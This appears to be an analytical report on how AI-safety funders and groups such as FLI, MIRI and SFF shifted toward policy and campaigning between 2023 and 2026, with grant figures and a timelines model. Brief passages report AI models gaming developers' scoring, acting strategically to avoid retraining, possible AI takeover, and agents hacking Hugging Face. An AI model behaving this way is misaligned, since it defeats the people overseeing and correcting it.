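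The Statement contains no forecast of when superintelligence might become possible. A prohibition would be equally useful whether that happened in 2028 or 2045, provided it was in force beforehand. FLI's decision to campaign for one in 2025 is some evidence that it did not expect to have decades to prepare, since it could otherwise have spent the money on other risks. But someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 might also start early, because treaties take a long time.

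The two documents differ most on who can stop development. The 2023 letter asked labs to pause, and asked governments to step in only if the labs didn't. The Statement calls for a prohibition, which only governments can impose. Because one country's law wouldn't bind a company in another, the prohibition would need some kind of international agreement, though the Statement doesn't mention one. The Statement also requires public support before development can proceed, even if every scientist agrees that superintelligence is safe. The 2023 letter had no such requirement.

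### The campaigns of 2026

In January 2026 FLI invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. The meeting was so secret that guests didn't know who else was coming until they entered the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Church leaders and conservative academics sat with union representatives, and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president met supporters of Donald Trump.

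FLI released the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March. According to Dawn, it contains 34 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power, protecting human experience, preserving human agency and liberty, and holding companies accountable. Tegmark, who helped coordinate the project, told reporters that AI had "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish" but that companies were in a "race to replace" people.

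In its preamble to the declaration, FLI used that phrase to connect current complaints about AI with the danger it had always worried about. In FLI's account, AI would first replace people as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs, and finally in positions where they make decisions. A parent who dislikes chatbots that pretend to be friends and a researcher who fears losing control of superintelligence can both see their concern in this sequence.

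FLI had already started advertising. On 9 February, Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that FLI could spend up to $8 million on "Protect What's Human", beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that FLI was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina alone. FLI used the advertisements to call for "commonsense safety standards" and to try to persuade state lawmakers that they were running out of time.

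In March FLI also began working with Florida's state agencies, which the governor had directed to produce training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Later in the year FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting in Washington that drew more than 650 people, according to its *Communications* page.

FLI also turned to the courts. Its newsletter announced a litigation hub and, a little later, a brief that FLI had filed as an outside party in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. In July FLI published policy papers arguing for holding AI companies accountable for catastrophic harm and for treating AI legally as a product. Lawsuits are useful to campaigners who doubt that Congress will act soon, because courts can apply existing law. But nobody could collect damages for human extinction, so liability would have to help prevent it by making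 companies or their insurers afraid of smaller disasters.

These demands are more numerous than the Statement's, and mostly milder. A state can pass a law on AI companions without anyone agreeing about superintelligence. On 28 September, however, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. This is closer to the 2023 letter, because he wanted companies to restrict at once something they were already doing. It also addresses a gap in the Statement, which leaves unclear at what point AI work becomes the development of superintelligence.

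### Grants and campaign spending

FLI recorded $372.7 million in grants to charitable organizations in 2022 and less than $10 million in 2023. The 2022 figure probably consists almost entirely of FLI's endowment moving to related organizations, so the drop probably does not reflect a collapse in grantmaking.

The later accounts support this reading. FLI had net assets of only $1.2 million at the end of 2023, yet the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* says that FLI's endowment covered nearly all of its 2024 costs. The report puts income for 2024 at about $85,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for the same year show $21.1 million in contributions. Nearly all of that was in the form of investments, and the rest came to about $87,000. FLI evidently doesn't count money from the endowment as income, though its accounts record it as contributions from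 outside.

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director, gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, more than 99% of its revenue. FLI's spending in any year therefore depends largely on how much it and its related organizations decide to withdraw from the endowment.

Leaving aside 2022, the audited figures in millions of dollars are as follows.

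| Year | Grants to other charities | FLI's own programs | Marketing (mostly within own programs) | All spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 16.3 |
| 2024 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 17.4 |
| 2025 | 26.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 46.2 |

Campaigning did not replace grants at FLI. From 2023 to 2025, grants and spending on FLI's own programs, which include its policy work and public outreach, both grew by a factor of about 2.9. Grants fell by 21% in 2024 while spending on FLI's own programs rose by 41%, but FLI wrote in its report for that year that it saw "significant potential to expand our grantmaking activities", and grants nearly quadrupled in 2025. Marketing spending grew sixfold over the two years, from 6% of all spending to 13%.

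FLI added campaigning to its grantmaking. Its 2026 advertising campaign alone could cost more than all its marketing in 2025, so the balance between campaigning and grantmaking may look different once FLI publishes its 2026 accounts.

The pause letter had almost no effect on these figures. FLI's earlier statement, which uses slightly different definitions, shows spending on its own programs rising from $5.1 million in 2022 to $5.4 million in 2023. Collecting signatures costs much less than persuading voters in five states. Spending therefore indicates fairly well when FLI began trying to reach the general public, but it is a poor guide to when FLI changed its mind about campaigning.

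The purpose of the grants also changed, which the totals don't show. The 37 grants of 2015 went to research projects. In its report for 2024, FLI highlighted six grants worth about $4.2 million, and most of that money went to organizations that inform or influence policy. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received $1.85 million, and the Federation of American Scientists received $1.5 million to study how AI affects nuclear, biological and other risks and to inform policy on them. Encode, a youth advocacy group, received $250,000, and a program for journalists investigating AI received $150,000. Only one of the six grants went to a university, $109,564 for research on the economics of transformative AI.

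Some newer programs at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) pay other people to campaign. Its *Our work* page lists grants for engaging the public and particular groups "in the movement" for safe AI, for people who make online videos about AI, and for religious groups to express their hopes and fears about it. FLI presumably thinks that a pastor or a popular video maker can persuade people who would ignore an academic. It records these payments as grants in its accounts if the recipient is a charity.

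FLI has continued to fund research. In 2024 it appointed two doctoral and two postdoctoral fellows, its third such class. It also contributed to a funding round for hardware that could enforce limits on AI chips. The 2025 accounts don't list recipients, so it's unclear from them how much of that year's $26.7 million in grants went to research. Buterin could be right that FLI made political action its main method, even though its grants almost tripled.

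### FLI's reasons

Tegmark and Aguirre's explanation in the 2024 report is mostly about companies. They wrote that accelerating AI development had confirmed their warnings about voluntary commitments, and that profit was pushing companies to cut corners on safety without oversight. They added that the "race toward AGI shows no signs of slowing" and that this made their mission more urgent than ever. Brakel made the same point about the promises that 16 technology companies gave before the 2024 Seoul summit, saying that "goodwill alone is not sufficient".

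Aguirre and Tegmark repeated this point in 2026. In February, during a dispute between an AI company and the Department of War, Tegmark said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". When the White House set up a working group on AI in May, Aguirre called the move a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate".

FLI apparently told Buterin in private that it had changed its method because AGI was coming quickly and because someone had to oppose the AI companies' large lobbying budgets. He reported this in a post explaining why he disagreed with FLI, so he had little motive to make its reasons sound better than they were. The reasons are consistent with what FLI's leaders said in public.

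These reasons support different parts of FLI's strategy. If companies won't restrain themselves, a government has to, even if AGI is 30 years away. Rapid progress explains why FLI stopped relying on research and expert meetings, which take years to change a law. The lobbying budgets explain the advertisements. An organization that spends $46 million a year can't outspend companies worth hundreds of billions, but it can try to make voters care enough that lobbying matters less.

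FLI also tries to stay independent of the companies it criticizes. According to its *Finances* page, it accepts no donations from large technology companies or from any company trying to build AGI. The page names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. Musk funded FLI's first grants before he founded his own AI company.

### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, and others objected that the Statement on Superintelligence didn't explain how a moratorium would work and ignored how hard one would be to carry out. Scott Alexander, the blogger who reviewed Cotra's forecasts, replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. This is a sensible defense of a first step, since few people would spend a year drafting a treaty that nobody seemed to want. FLI also had a partial answer, because Aguirre had described limits on computing power months earlier,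 although signing the Statement didn't mean endorsing his plan.

The conditions for lifting the ban are harder to defend, because FLI doesn't say who would decide when they have been met. It claims that more than half of AI experts see a one-in-ten chance that AI will cause human extinction. If so, the field is far from consensus on safety, and a determined minority could withhold its agreement even after great progress. A supporter could argue that a minority of experts should be able to block something that might kill everyone, but the prohibition may well then be permanent in practice, and people who signed expecting a delay might not have agreed to that.

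The requirement for public support may add less than it appears to. In a poll that accompanied the Statement, about two in three US adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable. Many of them seem to object on safety grounds, so a convincing scientific consensus that it was safe might also win public support.

AI companies say that AGI will cure cancer and end poverty. If they're right, a prohibition would also lead to preventable deaths every year it delayed AGI. FLI doubts that these benefits require such powerful systems. In 2024 it gave ten researchers $15,000 each to study what AI could do about poverty, health, energy and climate change, on the grounds that nobody knew what level of capability would be needed. In his essay, Aguirre also proposes alternatives to build instead of AGI. The dispute therefore depends largely on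 how much good narrower systems can do, a factual question that FLI's grants address but won't settle.

Buterin's strongest criticism is that when governments restrict a dangerous technology, they exempt their own national security agencies, which are often a source of the danger. He gave the example of government laboratories that may leak pathogens. If a ban on superintelligence exempted the military, it could leave the most secretive developers free to continue.

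Aguirre's study *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than give it to whoever built them. If generals believed this, they would have a selfish reason to stay out of the race, and an exemption would be much less tempting. But they would also have to know when to stop, because an AI slightly short of superintelligence might still be controllable and militarily valuable. FLI has helped fund hardware that enforces limits on chips. This would make it easier to detect cheating by another country, but it wouldn't prevent a government from exempting itself.

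Buterin also thinks FLI's approach could concentrate power. He described its main strategy on biological risks as building safeguards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. He called this "very fragile", because users can get around the safeguards, for example by retraining the model. He warned that people who rely on such safeguards will next want to ban AI models that anyone can download and modify, and may end up helping one supposedly good company dominate everyone else. FLI opposes that outcome too, and avoiding concentrated power is one of the declaration's five themes. Buterin said he was "heartened" by the declaration and by FLI's research on the subject. Still, large companies would probably find it easier than small ones to meet rules strict enough to stop a dangerous developer.

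He had raised these concerns with FLI several times before going public in March 2026. FLI describes his gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. An unconditional gift leaves FLI free to change its methods, but his disappointment is understandable, because the plan FLI showed him before he gave the coins covered all the major risks and included projects to promote peace and better public reasoning.

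Campaigning can also drive away an organization's other allies. FLI began by inviting AI developers to a conference, and it now has experts grade their companies and calls for a ban on what some of them are trying to build. It has also put its name beside those of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, whom many of its longtime supporters presumably dislike. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, considers this political breadth an advantage. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

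Whether they want the same thing is less certain. In a February 2026 survey, FLI showed 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements (*New Poll*, 2026). FLI reported that 83% agreed with the most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI. But few people seem likely to choose the opposite, and agreeing with the principle doesn't commit anyone to a particular law. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing experts who work on AI safety, found that existential risk came last among the public's possible concerns about AI, after job losses and damage to human relationships.

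This helps explain why FLI's advertisements are about protecting what is human and its work in Florida is about chatbots. It also creates a risk that a legislature will pass strong laws on AI companions, satisfy most of the voters FLI has mobilized, and leave companies free to keep working on superintelligence. FLI's supporters can answer that a legislature that has regulated AI companies once will find it easier to do so again, and that a coalition formed over chatbots will already exist when a more frightening system appears.

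## Other organizations that changed course, and some that did not

FLI added campaigning without cutting its grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, also turned to campaigning in 2023, but it made research a lower priority. MIRI had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for longer than any of the three main organizations, so its staff already believed AI was dangerous before ChatGPT was released. The biggest change was in their estimate of the chance that anyone would make AI safe in time.

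### MIRI turns from research to policy

MIRI had changed plans several times before. Its founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to reliably pursue what people want. It later spent several years building communities of people interested in existential risk, then several more on the theory of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. In 2017 it started a research program that involved much more engineering. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that this program had "largely failed".

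MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in October 2023, announced one in January 2024. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. MIRI would continue its research, but probably give it lower priority than policy and communication.

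Bourgon acknowledged that such an agreement would be very hard to reach, which was why MIRI had until recently put much more hope in technical work, even though researchers had made little progress. Then its staff became less hopeful about alignment and more hopeful about persuading people. *Time* magazine published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and readers took it more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended in 2023, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

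Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. He gave no figures, but suppose MIRI's staff had once put the chance of success at 10% for technical research and 1% for an international agreement. If their estimate for research then fell to 1% and their estimate for an agreement rose to 3%, they would have good reason to switch to policy despite being much more pessimistic overall.

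MIRI mostly lost hope in research before the favorable public reaction of 2023. Soares gave up on the engineering program in 2020, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't see a way out through hard work alone. MIRI therefore had reason to leave its old plan well before it had a promising new one.

AI timelines changed less. Bourgon wrote that MIRI's staff already had short timelines, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median expectation was AGI in nine years, and one person expected it in 52. Shorter timelines reduce the chance of solving alignment in time, but MIRI also thought that most alignment researchers were avoiding the hardest parts of the problem, and that ten more years of that wouldn't have helped much. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't attempt alignment at all until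 they had found ways to make themselves smarter.

One person at MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and should use it to produce evidence useful for safety standards. This person expected more from influencing AI companies over the next one to three years than from regulation. An outside critic thought MIRI would probably discourage people from doing technical research without gaining political influence. That would be a serious loss if the research had a good chance of working, but MIRI had come to doubt that it did.

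### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and FLI, is a MIRI donor. In *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) called him the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the threat from AI. Tallinn's concern, like MIRI's, was well established before 2022.

In 2020, before the AI boom, he had also committed to minimum donations through 2024, which he announced in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*. The minimum for 2024 was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, so it depended on that price and not on his views about AI. It came to $42 million, and Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported giving $51 million.

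A reader asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for spending the rest, given his timelines. Tallinn said he didn't, and that his timelines were "quite uncertain". He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious what he should spend it on.

Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recruits a changing group of "recommenders" to assess applications. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), each recommender estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn estimates how much he values letting each recommender direct more money. Software combines these estimates, and he can adjust the result. The grants can therefore change because SFF has new recommenders, or because Tallinn trusts some of them more than others, without anyone changing their mind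 about AI.

The totals below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the fund's later notices.

| Year | Total, in millions | Format and priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $19.4 | Two general rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1 | Two general rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3 | Two general rounds, including $9.6 million organized by another program, Lightspeed Grants |
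| 2024 | $24.0 | Tracks for freedom and fairness added; a separate round for safeguards built into hardware |
| 2025 | $34.9 | Same tracks; pledges to match other donors' gifts |
| 2026 | $63.6 (main round only) | Same tracks; separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement |

SFF describes its purpose broadly, as the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. The tracks it added in 2024 have more political aims. The Freedom Track is for preventing AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, and the Fairness Track is for resisting monopolies and giving more people a say in how AI develops.

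*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that about 86% of SFF's 2025 funding went to AI. Its author had the impression that earlier rounds gave more to other areas, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war, but hadn't analyzed those rounds as closely.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender for SFF in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he recalled struggling to find worthy applications in 2021. He found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many of them from organizations that were outgrowing what SFF could support. He most valued organizations that influence the AI policies of companies or governments in ways he thought were right. He also valued unconventional technical research, and gave low priority to talent development programs because he expected other recommenders to support them.

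Zvi wrote that he "continue[d]" to value policy work most, which suggests that his view wasn't new. Policy grants may have grown partly because there were more good policy organizations to fund. SFF may also have become more flexible about which groups it could fund. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who once advised SFF on some of its grants, told readers that its rules excluded political advocacy groups. In 2025, SFF's recommendations included $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which does advocacy.

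The three largest grants that year went to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* ($2.0 million), the AI Policy Institute ($1.6 million) and MIRI ($1.6 million). By then, none of the three mainly did technical alignment research. Nearly all of MIRI's grant came from the Freedom Track, where Zvi was a recommender. The Main Track, where Bourgon and Soares were recommenders, contributed only $46,000. Most of MIRI's grant was a matching pledge, which MIRI would receive only if other donors also gave. Tallinn hoped such pledges would get applicants to raise money more widely, because competition for SFF's funds had become "ridiculous".

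SFF had planned for the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million, but it directed $14 million. Given how the process works, Tallinn probably trusted the track's recommenders more than SFF had expected. The policy and advocacy grants therefore reflect his judgment of the recommenders as well as how they assessed the organizations.

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second funder. The grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists for the main round add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including $9 million in matching pledges, and $29 million from Moskovitz, assuming the amounts follow the order of the donors' names. Tallinn gave almost the same amount as in 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz. Moskovitz was also delegating some of his grant decisions to a process that Coefficient Giving doesn't run.

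PauseAI Global, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI, received about $1.5 million, two-thirds of it from Tallinn. But the three largest totals in the round went to other kinds of work. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received the most, $3.7 million, and the next two totals went to technology projects at the nonprofit Convergent Research.

SFF's sister company also offered a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies check each other's security under independent supervision. The offer suggests that the donor thought the companies could still be persuaded.

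### The Transformative AI Fund

Most of these grants are too large for someone with an idea and no organization. The Long-Term Future Fund used to serve such people. It was part of EA Funds, which pools donations and has specialists choose the grants. From 2017 on, the fund made more than 820 grants averaging about $42,000, for a total of just under $35 million. In 2026 EA Funds closed the fund and started the Transformative AI Fund, with a new full-time team.

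The new fund still makes small grants, typically under $150,000, to new projects. It mainly supports technical safety, AI governance, forecasting and field-building. It no longer supports work on pandemics or nuclear weapons unless it also involves AI, because the fund's staff see fewer opportunities there and have limited expertise. A small minority of grants may support work on questions such as whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally.

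The change has more to do with money than with AI timelines. EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that people who got rich on AI could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy. Ransohoff expects much of the early money to go toward making the transition to advanced AI go well. EA Funds thinks the field has too few organizations to use it. Many programs train people, but few help them start organizations. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a founder tries, but most large funders don't make grants that small.

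Ransohoff considers the next 12 to 18 months especially important because organizations need time to grow before the money arrives. Rodriguez said a point of no return might come in the same period. Like Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, the Transformative AI Fund assumes that new organizations will still have time to be useful. The fund's staff may also believe in short timelines, but their argument doesn't depend on that belief.

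The new fund started with only about $1 million and was looking for more. EA Funds hopes to repeat the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it attributes mainly to hiring a full-time leader and a strong team. The old fund's identity had depended heavily on the people who ran it, and they were leaving. The change was therefore partly about staffing, and EA Funds would have had to respond to the departures even if nobody had thought AI more urgent.

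### Organizations that kept or added other causes

EA Funds narrowed one fund but kept its Animal Welfare Fund, so donors who care most about animals could keep giving to it. Coefficient Giving also stayed broad. In 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it directed $87 million to charities that GiveWell recommended, and Berger wrote that these were still among the best uses of philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion for 2026, up from the $175 million it had promised in December 2025.

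Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge. It expected Good Ventures and other funders to give more later, and wanted to create giving opportunities for them as well as meet immediate needs. This reasoning, applied here to malaria and vaccination, is close to EA Funds' argument for the Transformative AI Fund. Preparing for future donors makes sense only if global health will still need them several years from now. Someone sure that AI would soon either end poverty or kill everyone would not expect that.

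The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) broadened its scope in 2026, planning three separate rounds of $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* explains that SFF wanted to support more kinds of organizations and saw compassion as essential to a good future. If SFF gave what it planned, the three rounds would make up roughly 9–16% of its total for the year.

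The case for each of these rounds still involves AI. AI may speed up clean energy but also increase the demand for power. How people treat animals now may influence the values that developers build into AI. Human enhancement might let people keep up with AI, which is similar to what Soares and Yudkowsky want. Still, applicants for the climate and animal rounds don't have to work on AI, so SFF was also accepting work outside AI safety.

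Balsa Research, which Zvi founded and which began work in 2023, is a much smaller example. It wants to reform the Jones Act, a century-old law that restricts shipping between American ports. It hired a full-time policy analyst in May 2026 and hoped to raise $650,000 to grow further. Zvi (2026) wrote that AI had to be his central focus but that other things mattered too, partly because people need hope for the future and evidence that fighting for it can work. So someone can consider AI the most important problem and still want an organization to work on something else, especially when few others are.

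### The changes compared

The dates below are when each organization announced the change or began to act on it. Its staff may have changed their minds earlier.

| Organization | Date | Direction | Stated reason | Main donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 2023–2026 | Many more AI grants, especially for technical research; other causes kept | Faster AI progress, little other funding, better research opportunities | Good Ventures |
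| 80,000 Hours | March 2025 | Most new work on AGI | AGI plausible by 2030 and still open to influence | Coefficient Giving |
| FLI | 2023–2026 | Public campaigns added to grants | Companies won't restrain themselves, and AGI is coming quickly | Vitalik Buterin, through his 2021 gift |
| MIRI | 2023, announced January 2024 | Policy and communication ahead of research | Alignment unlikely to be solved in time; public more receptive | Several, including Tallinn |
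| SFF | 2024–2026 | More for AI policy and advocacy, then separate rounds for other causes | For the separate rounds, a wish to support more kinds of work | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| EA Funds | 2026 | Long-Term Future Fund replaced by one for AI; Animal Welfare Fund kept | Too few organizations to use the money about to arrive | Donors of all sizes |
| Balsa Research | No change | Shipping law | Other problems matter too | Various grants and donations |

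## Changed beliefs as an explanation

Most of these organizations said they moved because they had learned something. People rarely give unflattering reasons for their decisions, so this explanation is more convincing when it comes from someone who used to expect the opposite. The best example is Alexander Berger, who spent most of his time at Open Philanthropy on global health and US policy. He wrote in Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter that he was at first skeptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In each of the last few years, he told himself that AI progress might stay fast but half expected it to slow down, and he changed his mind when it didn't. He added in a footnote that extrapolating from recent experience like this can also drive financial bubbles.

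Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, also came to AI from global health and farm animal welfare, though she had once worked at the AI company DeepMind, according to her staff profile (*Emily Oehlsen*). She now leads the AI and biosecurity grantmaking, so she presumably wrote *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its author's timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue growth, and daily use of AI.

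Spending increased as these views changed. According to the same post, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

In theory, as Cotra pointed out in 2022, shorter timelines should move money to AI from other work, but Coefficient Giving was spending more on nearly everything. Its biosecurity grants also grew from $30 million to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million in 2026 by the time of the post. Some of that growth may still reflect concern about AI, which could help people design pathogens. The growth in spending on global health and farm animal welfare is harder to explain this way.

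### Five beliefs

An organization can change its mind about when AGI will arrive, how likely a catastrophe is, whether technical work can succeed in time, whether policy can work, or whether AI companies can be trusted.

80,000 Hours and Berger both said they had come to expect AGI or transformative AI sooner, as Cotra had in 2022, and Coefficient Giving's post describes the same change in its author's views. MIRI's timelines were already short. But short timelines don't fully explain the changes in strategy, because many people who share them aren't alarmed. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, from the blog Planned Obsolescence that Cotra ran with the journalist Kelsey Piper, points out that even people relatively skeptical of existential risk now often expect AGI in five or ten years.

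There is less evidence that beliefs about catastrophe changed. MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspend the most advanced AI research, but its staff had been very worried for years. In a 2022 paper that Open Philanthropy listed among its staff's key writings, Cotra argued that AI would more likely than not take over if companies raced ahead using the most straightforward methods. Berger was much more hopeful, writing in March 2025 that he expected the most likely outcomes to be "profoundly positive", as Karnofsky had in 2016.

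The evidence did change. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe should be a global priority. Researchers had also found models exploiting flaws in how developers scored them and acting strategically to avoid retraining. Open Philanthropy had worried about such risks since 2015, and this evidence made its existing belief easier to defend.

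Two organizations moved in opposite directions on technical work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes growing pessimism about whether anyone will solve alignment in time, while Berger expected the returns to technical research to keep growing as models improved. Both could be right, because Berger was considering what another grant would achieve, while MIRI was considering whether the whole effort would succeed. If better models let a grant raise the chance of success by two percentage points instead of one, the grant is twice as valuable, even if the total chance is still only 5%.

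MIRI had become somewhat more hopeful about policy because it thought ChatGPT's release had shifted the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming extreme. Berger's hopes rose and then fell, and in March 2025 he wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and helped cause the backlash. Open Philanthropy kept funding AI policy throughout, so these grants are a poor guide to how hopeful it was.

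FLI expressed the most distrust of AI companies. Berger and Oehlsen said, more mildly, that companies have fairly weak commercial incentives to invest in safety. They gave this as a reason for philanthropists to work on AI at all, and didn't describe it as a recent discovery. 80,000 Hours warned that someone working at an AI company could do a lot of accidental harm, but didn't tell people to avoid such jobs. None of the three described losing trust in AI companies, and FLI's leaders said that events had confirmed their warnings. Distrust therefore better explains why FLI wanted laws than why it began advertising in 2026.

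### What an action reveals

Suppose an organization has to choose between two kinds of work. Short-horizon work, such as briefing lawmakers on a bill, helps only if AGI comes early. Long-horizon work, such as paying for doctorates, helps only if AGI comes later. Let *p* be the chance that AGI comes early, *S* the value of short-horizon work if it does, and *L* the value of long-horizon work if it doesn't. Short-horizon work then has an expected value of *pS*, and long-horizon work (1 − *p*)*L*. Short-horizon work wins when

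*p* > *L* / (*L* + *S*).

With *S* = 3 and *L* = 1, the threshold is 25%. An organization that puts *p* at 20% expects 0.6 from short-horizon work and 0.8 from long-horizon work, so it chooses long-horizon work. If its estimate rises to 30%, the values become 0.9 and 0.7, and it switches. Outsiders who see the switch will naturally conclude that its timelines have shortened.

Suppose the organization still puts *p* at 20%, but lawmakers start listening and *S* rises to 5. The threshold falls to 1/6, or about 16.7%. Short-horizon work is now worth 1.0 against 0.8, so the organization switches without changing its view of timelines.

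The same can happen if long-horizon work starts to look less useful. If *S* is still 3 but *L* falls to 0.5, the threshold is about 14%. This resembles the change at MIRI, where staff lost hope in a long research program, although the international agreement it now seeks might also take many years.

A change in the estimated risk of catastrophe has a different effect. If AI turns out to be twice as dangerous whenever it arrives, work to prevent a catastrophe is worth twice as much in both cases. *S* becomes 6 and *L* becomes 2, so the threshold is still 25%. The organization has no new reason to hurry, but it may have a reason to move from other causes to AI safety. Suppose malaria work is worth 0.9 whenever AGI arrives. With *p* at 20%, the best AI work is worth 0.8 before the danger doubles, which is less than malaria work, and 1.6 afterward, which is more.

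With the original values, raising *p* from 20% to 40% would change both decisions, because short-horizon work would then be worth 1.2, more than either long-horizon work or malaria. 80,000 Hours' explanation is therefore coherent, since shorter timelines alone could justify both dropping most other topics and moving faster.

Real organizations split their effort, so they may never cross a threshold. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on one kind of work adds the same amount of good. The best share for short-horizon work is then *pS* / (*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*). With *p* = 20%, *S* = 3 and *L* = 1, that share is 43%. It rises to 56% if *p* alone rises to 30% or if *S* alone rises to 5, so even someone who could see the whole budget couldn't tell which of the two had changed.

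The model also assumes that each kind of work is useless in the other case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that research aimed at an early AGI builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AGI comes later. If such work is still worth 0.4 when AGI is late, the original 25% threshold falls to 0.6/3.6, or about 16.7%, the same as when lawmakers started listening. An organization that put *p* at 20% would therefore again choose short-horizon work.

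Coefficient Giving's post says most of its AI work is worth doing even under long timelines, so $1 billion in grants is much weaker evidence of its timelines than the amount suggests. For example, in 2026 it approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and that work would be useful whether AGI came in 2029 or 2040. Claire Zabel's team is better evidence, because it plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Coefficient Giving would have little use for such a team unless it saw a serious chance of transformative AI arriving that soon.

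### The beliefs and the later evidence

Beliefs about AI capabilities are the easiest to check. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. By May, METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Berger reported that models had also reached benchmarks much sooner than most domain experts and superforecasters had predicted, though the domain experts' predictions were closer.

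Forecasts of when AGI will arrive changed less. The median Metaculus forecast was June 2033 when Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025, and October 2032 in late July 2026. In an interview that month, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. Fast progress on software tasks doesn't settle the disagreement, because it's unclear how much of a person's job those tasks cover.

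| Stated belief | Who and when | Evidence to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is fast and may well stay fast | 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Models outgrew METR's tasks and beat most benchmark forecasts | Borne out |
| AGI is plausible by 2030 | 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Metaculus median of October 2032; Ord expects about a decade; Rodriguez fears a point of no return within 12–18 months | Undecided |
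| Extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely unless governments suspend the research | MIRI, 2024 | No suspension and no such catastrophe; OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face | Undecided |
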